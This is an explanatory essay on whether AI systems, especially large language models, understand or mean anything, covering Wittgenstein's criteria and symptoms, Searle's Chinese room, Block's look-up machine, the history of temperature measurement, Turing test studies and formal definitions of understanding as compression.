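# Measurable correlates and formal definitions of understanding and meaning in AI systems

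## What is the difference between defining understanding and measuring a correlate of it?

People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand what they say and whether their words mean anything. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists approach the question in two ways. Some try to define understanding exactly and then check whether a given system fits the definition. Others look for a correlate, a measurable quantity that tends to vary with understanding but isn't the same thing, such as success on unfamiliar problems. A correlate becomes an indicator once someone has given a reason to use it as evidence of understanding.

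Today the argument is mostly about large language models. A large language model is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether such models understand language. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) defends the title's claim against the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who hold that the models "only manipulate the form of language".

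### What there is to observe

Researchers can examine a language model's output, internal activity and training history. The output is the easiest to examine, because anyone can put questions to a model and score the replies. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Researchers can also record the model's internal activity. Defays (2026) explains in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence* that a model handles words and parts of words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and that relations between words, such as similarity or opposition, appear as geometric relations between the vectors. The training history consists of the text the model learned from and the corrections people gave it.

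Asking a model whether it understands adds little, because its answer is just another output. In February 2026 Defays asked ChatGPT whether it understood the text it generated, and it replied, "No. I predict patterns based on training data." Defays points out that introspection is unreliable even in people, and that developers train these systems to avoid claiming to have consciousness or agency. Studying internal activity can also mislead. A researcher who searches billions of numbers for a pattern may find one that makes sense to people but has little to do with how the model works.

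Understanding and meaning are also separate topics. Understanding is a relation between a system and a subject matter. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) put every question about understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is the system and T is the target. Both need to be specified. S might be language models in general, one particular trained model, or a model together with the person who coaches it through a problem. T might be English grammar, or the way objects fall. A system could understand one target but not another.

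The meaning of a word, a sentence or an internal state is what it is about, a property philosophers call intentionality. A person can utter a meaningful sentence without understanding it, as when a tourist reads a Hungarian notice aloud from a phonetic spelling. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The number itself has no connection to fruit, but one way to find out what the label is about is to look at the training history, in which human coders assigned 949 to pictures of strawberries.

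### Criteria and symptoms

In the 1930s, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished between criteria and symptoms. Hertzberg, in *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices*, explains the distinction with an example from football. The criterion of a goal is the ball crossing the line while in play, and anyone who denied that would not know what "goal" means in football. A roar from inside the stadium is a symptom. We learn from experience that it is a good sign the home team has scored, but it is occasionally misleading.

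Wittgenstein's own example was angina, here a disease of the throat. If doctors define angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, finding the bacillus settles the diagnosis by definition. An inflamed throat only supports the hypothesis that a patient has angina, because sore throats and the bacillus occurred together in earlier cases.

A constitutive definition of understanding would state what understanding consists in, and would apply to every case of understanding and to nothing else. A correlate is only a sign of understanding. An operational definition makes the result of a test the criterion for understanding. Block (1981) points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that this makes the measuring instrument infallible by definition. If intelligence is defined as passing a certain test, nobody can sensibly ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether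 one that failed did so for some irrelevant reason.

Everyday usage seldom settles which phenomena are criteria for applying a word and which are symptoms. Wittgenstein thought that most people, if pressed, could only decide arbitrarily, and that doctors get along perfectly well without deciding. Criteria can also change. Hertzberg notes that in some countries the legal criterion of death has shifted from the heart to the brain. Hertzberg also thinks that commentators have relied on Wittgenstein's short explanation of "criterion" more than his actual use of the word warrants, so it is safer to treat the distinction as a way of sorting claims than as a theory of meaning.

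"Angina", in the older sense of a throat infection, can be defined by the bacillus that causes it, but nobody has found a comparable defining feature for "understanding". A researcher who reports that a score correlates with understanding therefore has to explain what they compared the score with.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues show why this difference matters by comparing two systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes the distance from Newtonian physics as *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the inputs right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION can score lower because it ignores air resistance, which affected the falls recorded in the table.

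Two imaginary scientists, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, disagree about which system understands falling objects better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because it scored higher. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because it contains a formula for how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table contains only instances of that relationship. They agree on both scores, every entry in the table and the formula. More facts of that kind would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how performance relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark takes performance to be at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode takes it to be indirect evidence about what is inside the system.

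If the systems are asked about a time that is missing from the table, say 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Dr Benchmark can accept this result without adopting Dr Decode's view by counting only performance on new cases, and the two scientists then rank the systems alike. But if LOOK-UP is given a measured entry for every hundredth of a second that an examiner could ask about, it will beat EQUATION on every question, and Dr Benchmark will have to prefer the table again.

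Dr Decode's position also faces an objection. Suppose research showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying it. Chen and colleagues doubt that people would say this student understands the law, and internal structure that doesn't affect what the student does seems a poor candidate for understanding. They group the possible views by whether they appeal to internal models, abilities, causal history or subjective experience, and don't endorse any of them.

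### The Chinese room

The enlarged table raises the question of whether any performance, however good, could constitute understanding. The philosopher John Searle gave a well-known answer in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which responded to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although nothing in the story states this. Enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story.

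Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. The rules become so good, and he becomes so quick at following them, that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

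The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. First, if running the right program were enough for understanding, there would be a program that made anything running it understand Chinese. Second, Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. It follows that running a program is not enough. Because the room's outward behaviour is assumed to be perfect, the thought experiment also counts against defining understanding as behaviour. Searle further concluded that no program suffices by itself, whatever its internal steps, and that brains understand because of their particular causal powers. If he is right, this is also a problem for Dr Decode, at least where the internal structure in question is only the structure of a program.

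The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised everything and did the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still not know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

That answer is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that whoever understands Chinese would have to be Searle. The philosopher David Cole, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, asks what would happen if the people outside sent in questions such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. They would express memories and opinions that he does not have. If running the program does create a mind that understands Chinese,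 it is someone else's mind, and Searle's ignorance is no evidence against it. (Nor, of course, does this establish that there is such a mind.)

Other critics grant that the room as described understands nothing and propose to change it. The robot reply adds cameras, arms and legs. These are meant to provide grounding, the connection between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. Searle replied that the camera's signal would reach the man as more symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man shuffling paper is the wrong kind of link to the world, and that another kind might work. In the brain simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man operating water pipes and valves in place of the neurons, and found it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. The philosophers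 Paul and Patricia Churchland give very little weight to this sort of intuition. They compare it to waving a magnet, seeing no light, and concluding that the electromagnetic theory of light is false.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) objects that the parties to the Chinese room debate argue over who or what in the room understands without defining understanding. It proposes looking at the rulebook. Someone outside may ask, in Chinese, for the sum or product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so no finite list of questions and answers could cover them, and the rulebook would need to contain something like a method of arithmetic. Chen and colleagues liken the man in the room to LOOK-UP, but for arithmetic, at least, he would have to work more like EQUATION.

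### Block's look-up-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block's counterexample avoids the arithmetic because the conversation has a time limit. Block started from the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its typed answers from a person's, and revised it into the best behavioural definition he could construct. This definition says intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. It refers to a "capacity" so as to include people who are paralysed or would rather not talk. By "intelligence" Block meant the possession of thought or reason, and his argument applies to understanding with little change.

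The set of all possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, because a person can type only so much in an hour and there are only finitely many strings of that length. Block imagines an enormous team of programmers who go through this set and record every conversation in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of all its replies, including any good puns.

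The obvious objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. Block calculates that roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, at about a hundred sentences an hour, make (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine doesn't have to be feasible, because a definition must hold in every possible case and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. He also doesn't think the time limit makes the test unfair, since people can't keep up a conversation for five hundred years either.

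A subtler objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", a word people ordinarily apply based on what someone can do. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learns of the method stops thinking Jones is a genius, without changing what they mean by the word. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested saving the definition by also requiring the machine to produce its replies without an explosive growth in search. Block thinks this concedes his point, because the added requirement concerns what happens inside the machine.

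Block's conclusion is narrower than Searle's and easier to accept. He rules out one kind of processing, elementary search through a gigantic memory, but leaves open what kind intelligence requires. Martians whose minds worked on different principles from ours could be intelligent, and Block allows in a footnote that some symbol-manipulating systems could be too. So a person who thinks the Chinese room argument fails completely can still agree that behaviour alone does not define understanding. A determined behaviourist may still insist that the machine is intelligent, but must then accept that searching through a list can count as thinking.

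### Behaviour as evidence

Behaviour can still be good evidence of understanding if either argument is right, and both philosophers accepted this. Searle wrote that people would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit intentionality to a robot that behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, as long as they knew nothing more about it. When critics objected that people know one another's minds only through behaviour, he replied that his argument concerned what people attribute to someone when they say that person understands, not how they know it. Block likewise grants that people normally judge intelligence by inputs and outputs.

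Nobody can build a machine that stores 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. This objection fails against Block's conceptual point, but it is a good one when behavior is used as a measure. A real system that copes with long and unpredictable questioning must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations, so its success is evidence about how it works internally.

It is harder to say how informative such a correlate is. Block recalls a program of about two hundred lines by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, which picked out key words such as "father" and turned them into a psychiatrist's questions. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suspected that a program with a modest stock of recorded replies and some tricks like these might converse about as well as most people do. The corresponding worry about language models is that their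 training text contained the test questions or similar ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that the models generalise beyond their training data, and concludes that it is premature to dismiss their understanding outright. Chen and colleagues, however, cite work in which even top models that did well on common benchmarks struggled after minor changes to the test.

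The same score may also be better evidence of understanding for one candidate than for another. When a law student does well in the bar exam, examiners infer legal understanding, because in people a high score plausibly reflects relevant knowledge, abilities and experience. Chen and colleagues observe that a language model with the same score has no experience of legal practice and may lack the ability to handle new cases, which a high score indicates in humans. Inferring understanding from the score relies on assumptions about the candidate that come from human candidates.

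Knowing how a system works can cancel the evidence from its behaviour, but Searle and Block disagree about which discoveries would do so. Searle would stop attributing a mind to the robot if he learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. Every language model runs on such a program, so by his standard no language model's performance could count for much. Block would withdraw his judgement if he learned that the replies came from a tape. His objection applies only to systems that work somewhat like the tape machine, and researchers can investigate whether a particular language model does.

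## Can something be measured before it is defined?

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode knew every score and every formula and still disagreed, because they had no shared definition of understanding. But a quantity can be measured before it is defined, and temperature is the standard example. Craftsmen were making thermometers well over a century before William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave temperature a theoretical definition around 1850, and people learned a great deal from the readings in the meantime. Philosophers of measurement have tried to explain how this was possible, and their explanations bear on whether researchers could measure understanding without first defining it.

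### Operationalism

The American physicist Percy Bridgman held that a method of measurement already is a definition, a view philosophers call operationalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces this view partly to his laboratory, where he produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to devise a succession of new ones. Einstein's special theory of relativity also impressed him. In that theory, calling two distant events simultaneous has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to check, for instance by sending light from both events to the point midway between them. Bridgman concluded in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

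Bridgman accepted that, strictly speaking, each way of measuring length defines a separate concept, which should have its own name. Laying a ruler along a football pitch would define one concept, and timing light to the moon and back would define another. As a practical convenience, he let scientists keep the single word "length" as long as the methods gave the same number wherever both could be used. It is hard to say where splitting concepts this way would stop. Bridgman wondered whether someone measuring a moving street car should jump on from behind or let it pick them up in front, in case that made a difference. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of length and temperature would multiply endlessly, and that scientists would lose the simple, unified account of nature they seek.

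Strict operationalism would do the same thing to understanding. LOOK-UP beat EQUATION on one assessment and lost on another that used times missing from LOOK-UP's table. For a strict operationalist, the two assessments define different concepts, so the results don't conflict and the two scientists have nothing to argue about. Block's complaint about infallible instruments also applies, since nobody could call a new benchmark a better test of understanding than an old one.

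By 1938 Bridgman had admitted that his slogan went too far when people took it out of context. Psychologists meanwhile found a milder use for it. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding because he needed something he could control in an experiment, though he didn't deny that hunger is a feeling. The philosopher Uljana Feest reads definitions like Tolman's as provisional statements of which observations a scientist will count as signs of the thing under study. On her reading, an operational definition is a proposed indicator, and it can turn out to be a bad one.

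### The coordination problem

If temperature is more than the reading on a particular thermometer, someone has to show that the thermometer tracks it. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, describes the problem in steps. We want to measure a quantity *X*, here temperature, that we can't observe directly. We therefore infer it from something we can observe, *Y*, such as the height of a column of liquid. The inference needs a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). But to test *f* we would need to know both *X* and *Y*, and we have no way yet of finding *X*.

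Suppose an instrument maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each at the freezing and boiling points of water, and divides the space between the marks into a hundred equal parts. The three agree at 0 and 100 by construction, but when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26. At most one of them is right, and the maker has no trusted fourth thermometer to check them against.

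The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that the question of which liquid expands evenly has no answer until people agree to treat one liquid as the standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that this position makes the choice of a standard look arbitrary and permanent, whereas scientists chose their standards on evidence and later replaced them with better ones.

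### How temperature became measurable

People first judged temperature by touch, which gives a rough and sometimes inconsistent order from cold to hot. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. But touch was good enough for people to notice that liquid in a glass tube rises when its surroundings feel hotter. An instrument that shows this without a numbered scale is called a thermoscope. Once people trusted thermoscopes, they could use them to correct judgments made by touch, as with the lukewarm water.

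To put numbers on the tube, investigators needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked his thermometers by his own standard (quoted in the NYU notes). Boiling water was an obvious candidate for a shared standard, but it did not always boil at the same temperature. According to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 because the best thermometers of the time differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference, and the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc showed that dissolved air also mattered. He spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. The temperature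 of steam at standard pressure turned out to be steadier than that of the water itself, so investigators adopted steam instead.

They did all this without an agreed temperature scale. This wasn't circular, because an investigator testing whether steam always has the same temperature only needs an instrument that returns to the same mark, even if the numbers beside the marks are wrong.

Fixed points did not settle how to measure the temperatures between them, so De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should give a mixture exactly halfway between. On his scale, which put boiling at 80, a mixture calculated to be at 40.0 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one, so he favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that it takes the same amount of heat to warm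 water by one degree at every temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption and argued that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc's figures. René-Just Haüy, who had a different theory of heat, argued that they were lower. Deciding between them would have required a thermometer that was already trusted.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing thermometers for consistency, a weaker requirement than accuracy. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another kind read 354. Regnault then filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and they passed because their readings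 stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. The test relied on almost no theory of heat, only on the principle that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. It did not prove that air thermometers were correct, because they could all be wrong in the same way. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from air thermometers by nearly 3 degrees.

Kelvin defined an absolute temperature scale using Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, and revised it after James Joule's work on turning heat into mechanical work and back. Joule and Kelvin then did experiments to connect this abstract scale with real gases. Afterwards physicists regarded the gas thermometer, which had been their best standard, as only approximately right.

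In *Sensory Measurements*, Barwich and Chang describe the sequence from mercury thermometers to gas thermometers to absolute temperature as an example of what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which people accept an imperfect standard, use it to learn more, and then correct it using what they learned. No stage follows logically from the one before. In Chang's view, the success of the later corrections justifies the early standards.

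The potter Josiah Wedgwood's attempt to measure the heat of his kilns shows what happens to a bad measure in such a process. Mercury thermometers fail at those temperatures because the mercury boils and the glass melts, so Wedgwood used the shrinkage of clay as his scale. Under Bridgman's rule, this would have been a new concept with no connection to the old one. Nobody at the time accepted that, since burning more fuel makes a kiln hotter just as it does a kettle. When Wedgwood converted his scale to Fahrenheit, his air furnace came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Daniell answered that anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could not be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. Other investigators timed how long a hot object took to cool, or measured how much ice it melted.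 The NYU notes quote Chang's verdict that these methods were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

The essay *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, by a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers a reason to count agreement among doubtful methods as evidence. If instruments built in different ways agree, the most likely explanation is that one underlying cause affects them all, and "temperature" is a good name for that cause. The essay adds that the instruments might instead be responding to separate properties that happen to correlate in the range people have examined. Agreement is therefore better evidence of a common cause when the instruments have little in common and the range is wide. Most language-model benchmarks consist of written questions with written answers, so agreement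 among them is weaker evidence than agreement between temperature measurements based on melting ice and on a cooling rod.

### Working without a finished definition

People used the word "hot" competently long before anyone could define it, and philosophers disagree about what happened to its meaning as physics advanced. Rudolf Carnap argued in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) that scientists replaced the vague everyday concept with an exact one. He called this kind of replacement "explication", and one of his examples was the step from "warm" to "temperature". He thought the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, have exact rules of use, lead to general laws, and be as simple as those demands allow. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

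A researcher who follows Carnap can define understanding as, for example, success on unfamiliar problems of a certain kind, and defend the definition by pointing to what people discover with it. The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that this approach risks changing the subject. Showing that a language model has a precisely defined property called "understanding" will not reassure someone who doubts that it understands grief.

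Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), gave an account on which the subject need not change. People originally picked out heat by the sensation it gives them. According to Kripke, that sensation fixed what the word "heat" referred to but was never part of what heat is, and heat would still exist if nobody could feel it. Physicists later discovered that people had been referring to the motion of molecules all along. Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that this liquid would not be water, even in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart.

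If "understanding" works like this, it refers to whatever is going on in clear cases, such as a student who can explain Newton's law of gravitation and use it correctly. Psychologists and neuroscientists can look for the underlying state without defining it first, using good explanations as a marker to help locate it. A language model might then show all the markers and lack the state, just as the liquid on Putnam's planet seems to be water but has a different composition.

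Measuring understanding before defining it depends on there being one underlying thing to find. Putnam noted that "jade" covers two different minerals, and "understanding" might cover several different states. The choice of examples matters too. If all the clear cases are human, what they have in common could be a feature of brains or a more abstract organisation that a computer can share. Physicists had no comparable problem with heat, because they could find it in stones and gases as easily as in people.

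In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed constructs, properties such as anxiety or reasoning ability that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from several measurements. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its nomological network, the set of lawlike relations that link it to other constructs and to observations. At least some of these relations must involve something observable. On their account, we would know exactly what anxiety is only if we knew all the laws it appears in, so in practice its meaning stays partly open while research goes on.

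The network also offers a reply to Bridgman, since two very different procedures can measure the same construct if known laws connect both to it. It also allows psychologists to trust a test over the standard that first supported it. Cronbach and Meehl's example was Alfred Binet's intelligence test, which psychologists initially took seriously because its scores matched schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils. Once the test was established, a high-scoring child whose teachers called him stupid no longer counted as evidence against it. Psychologists asked instead what was distorting the teachers' judgement. Scientists had come to trust thermoscopes over touch in much the same way. But well-tested laws eventually supported their choice, and a psychologist who overrules the teachers has far fewer laws to appeal to. A construct with only a few weak relations in its network has little meaning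 for a test to capture, which matters when researchers apply the idea to AI benchmarks.

### Turing's replacement question

Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He chose not to define "machine" and "think" by their ordinary usage, because the answer would then depend on an opinion poll. Instead, he replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked how interrogators would do if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

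Turing's proposal is closer to an explication than to an operational definition of thinking. It replaces the vague question "Can machines think?" with an exact one, and the way to judge the new question is by what people learn from asking it. Turing does sound like Bridgman when he calls the original question too meaningless to discuss, but he also allows that a machine might lose the imitation game while doing something that deserves to be called thinking. That would be a contradiction if winning were the definition of thinking.

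Researchers have now run the Turing test repeatedly. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen ran a public online version in which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its most successful prompt (the instructions given to the model beforehand). Humans passed in 66% of games, and ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's keyword program, passed in 22%. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a controlled experiment in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and humans 67%.

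Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, moved to the three-party format, which is closer to Turing's and harder for the machine. Participants from two separate populations talked to a person and an AI system at the same time, again for five minutes, and then chose which was human. The researchers randomised the experiment and registered their plan in advance. Participants guessing at random would pick the machine 50% of the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing. The researchers had instructed both models to adopt a humanlike persona. Participants picked GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, 21% of the time and ELIZA 23%.

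Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in only 27% of games, so it did far better than Turing had forecast. The result is also evidence against the simplest explanation of its success, that it retrieves replies from a store of every possible conversation. Block calculates that even a five-minute conversation of about eight sentences can go in roughly (10¹⁵)⁸ = 10¹²⁰ ways, too many for any computer to store.

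The result still didn't settle whether the model thinks or understands. Searle and Block had both imagined machines that converse perfectly, so a machine that actually converses well gives them no new objection to answer. The game also seems to measure how well a player matches participants' expectations of a person, rather than how much the player understands. Nearly a quarter of participants picked ELIZA, which only rearranges key words, over a living person, and GPT-4o, which can write a working computer program, did no better. A measure of understanding should not score those two equally. It should not score GPT-4.5 above humans either, at least not on the basis of a five-minute chat.

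The reasons participants gave support the same conclusion. In the 2023 games, they said they based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Jones and Bergen conclude that intelligence in the narrow sense is not enough to pass, and defend the test as a measure of natural communication and the ability to deceive. Turing's replacement question was fruitful on that account, though it turned out to be largely about impersonation.

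### Does understanding behave like temperature?

Thermometry started from an ordering of things from colder to hotter that almost everyone shared, and it is doubtful that understanding has such an ordering. In the most influential mathematical theory of measurement, to measure is to assign numbers to things so that relations between the numbers mirror relations between the things. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests the relation "is at least as capable as" between AI systems as a possible starting point. Numbers can represent that relation only if any two systems are comparable. But *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties* raises the case of one model that is better at programming in Python and another that is better at translating Latin. Neither is at least as capable as the other until someone decides how much each task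 counts.

Asking about only one target at a time, as Chen and colleagues do, helps but doesn't remove the problem. Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode ranked LOOK-UP and EQUATION in opposite orders on a single target. The makers of the first thermometers didn't face this kind of disagreement, because people already agreed that fire was hotter than ice. For understanding, the safest comparisons are those where one system does everything another does and more, for the right sort of reasons on anyone's view, but they leave many pairs of systems unranked.

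Fixed points are easier to find if they only have to be readings that repeat. ELIZA scored 22%, 22% and 23% in the three Turing-test studies, and people scored 66% and 67% in the first two. The percentages in the three-party test mean something slightly different, so ELIZA's similar score there may be partly luck. These are also fixed points only for seeming human to a stranger. Expert human performance is another candidate, and many benchmarks report it, but as with the bar exam, the same score may not mean the same thing in a person and a language model. Steam became a usable standard only after De Luc and others found out which conditions affected it. Researchers would similarly need to know what an expert's score depends on before they could use it as a standard for machines.

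Physical measurement rests on laws such as the additivity of length, which says that two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. AI evaluation has few such laws. Perrier notes that attributes such as capability, robustness and interpretability overlap and lack clear definitions, so there is little theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them. AI systems also change with further training, which makes it hard to tell an unreliable test from a real change in the system. The philosopher Eran Tal has doubted that the kind of repeated correction that worked for temperature could work for well-being questionnaires, and his doubt seems to apply at least as strongly to understanding.

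Barwich and Chang are more hopeful. Their evidence comes from tests of people's ability to smell, which is also hard to define. One common test kit, from the University of Pennsylvania, gives a single score. Another, Sniffin' Sticks, separately measures whether people can detect faint odours, tell odours apart and name them. Some patients who had lost part of the brain to surgery were worse at identifying odours but could detect faint ones as well as before, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Researchers discovered this with several imperfect tests and some knowledge of the brain, without needing a definition of the sense of smell. Research on understanding could likewise end up identifying several abilities in place of one, which would be progress even if none of them deserved to be called understanding.

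### Ranking without distances

Even if researchers agreed on how to rank systems by understanding, they might not be able to say how much better one system understands something than another. The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how much information their numbers carry. The numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, but the zero is arbitrary, so 60°C is not twice as hot as 30°C. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one value is twice another.

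Suppose three successive models score 20, 40 and 80 on a test of understanding. The second improvement looks twice as large as the first. If we take the logarithm of each score, the order stays the same but the two improvements become equal. When all we know is that a higher score goes with better understanding, neither scale is more correct, so the question of whether progress sped up has no answer.

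Psychologists have a way of getting more than a ranking out of test answers. In the model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance *p* that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the person's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. Each unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, so the units are equal in that sense and ability has an interval scale.

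Researchers disagree about whether this measures the attribute. The psychologist Joel Michell accuses his colleagues of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without seriously testing that assumption. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that a model such as Rasch's can fail to fit the data, so a good fit is indirect evidence that the attribute is quantitative. Physics provides a precedent for deriving distances from order alone. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved in 1964 that if the volume of a gas depends on its temperature and pressure in a suitably regular pattern, an observer who can only rank the volumes can construct scales with meaningful distances for both temperature and pressure. Ability and difficulty might affect success on a test in an equally regular way.

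Even a perfect fit would not show that the scale's equal units are equal amounts of understanding. They are units of success on those particular questions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a good fit does not determine what a questionnaire measures. Equal steps in the odds of correctly answering questions about gravity could correspond to very unequal steps in understanding gravity. Kelvin could solve the corresponding problem for thermometers because he had a theory that connected the expansion of a gas with something more fundamental, but no accepted theory yet does this for understanding.

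Some concepts may never have a single scale. The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt discuss poverty and social exclusion as concepts with so many sides that one number would lose much of what people mean by them. They recommend a table of separate indices, or different measures for different purposes. If understanding is like this, researchers could still measure parts of it well, but two models could differ on every part without either understanding more overall.

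## What formal definitions of understanding and meaning exist, and where do they fail?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions of understanding exact enough to write as formulas, though measuring understanding may not require one, since people made thermometers before they had defined temperature. These definitions can be tested with counterexamples, as Block did when he refuted the behavioural definition of intelligence with one imaginary machine. A definition fails if some system fits it but understands nothing, or if some system understands without fitting it.

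### Understanding as compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin wrote in 2006 that "comprehension is compression". A person who sees the pattern in a set of facts can describe them more briefly than someone who has to list them all. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace this idea through information theory and AI research, where many people equate understanding with compression. Daniel Wilkenfeld brought the idea into philosophy in 2018, arguing that people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they have a representation, and a way of using it, that generates useful information about the phenomenon from a shorter description.

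Let *D* be some data, *M* a model of the data, and *L* the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the data if

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*) < *L*(*D*)

*L*(*D*) is the length of the data written out in full. *L*(*M*) is the length of the written model, which might be a set of rules. *L*(*D*|*M*) is the length of what remains to be written once the model is available, such as starting values and exceptions.

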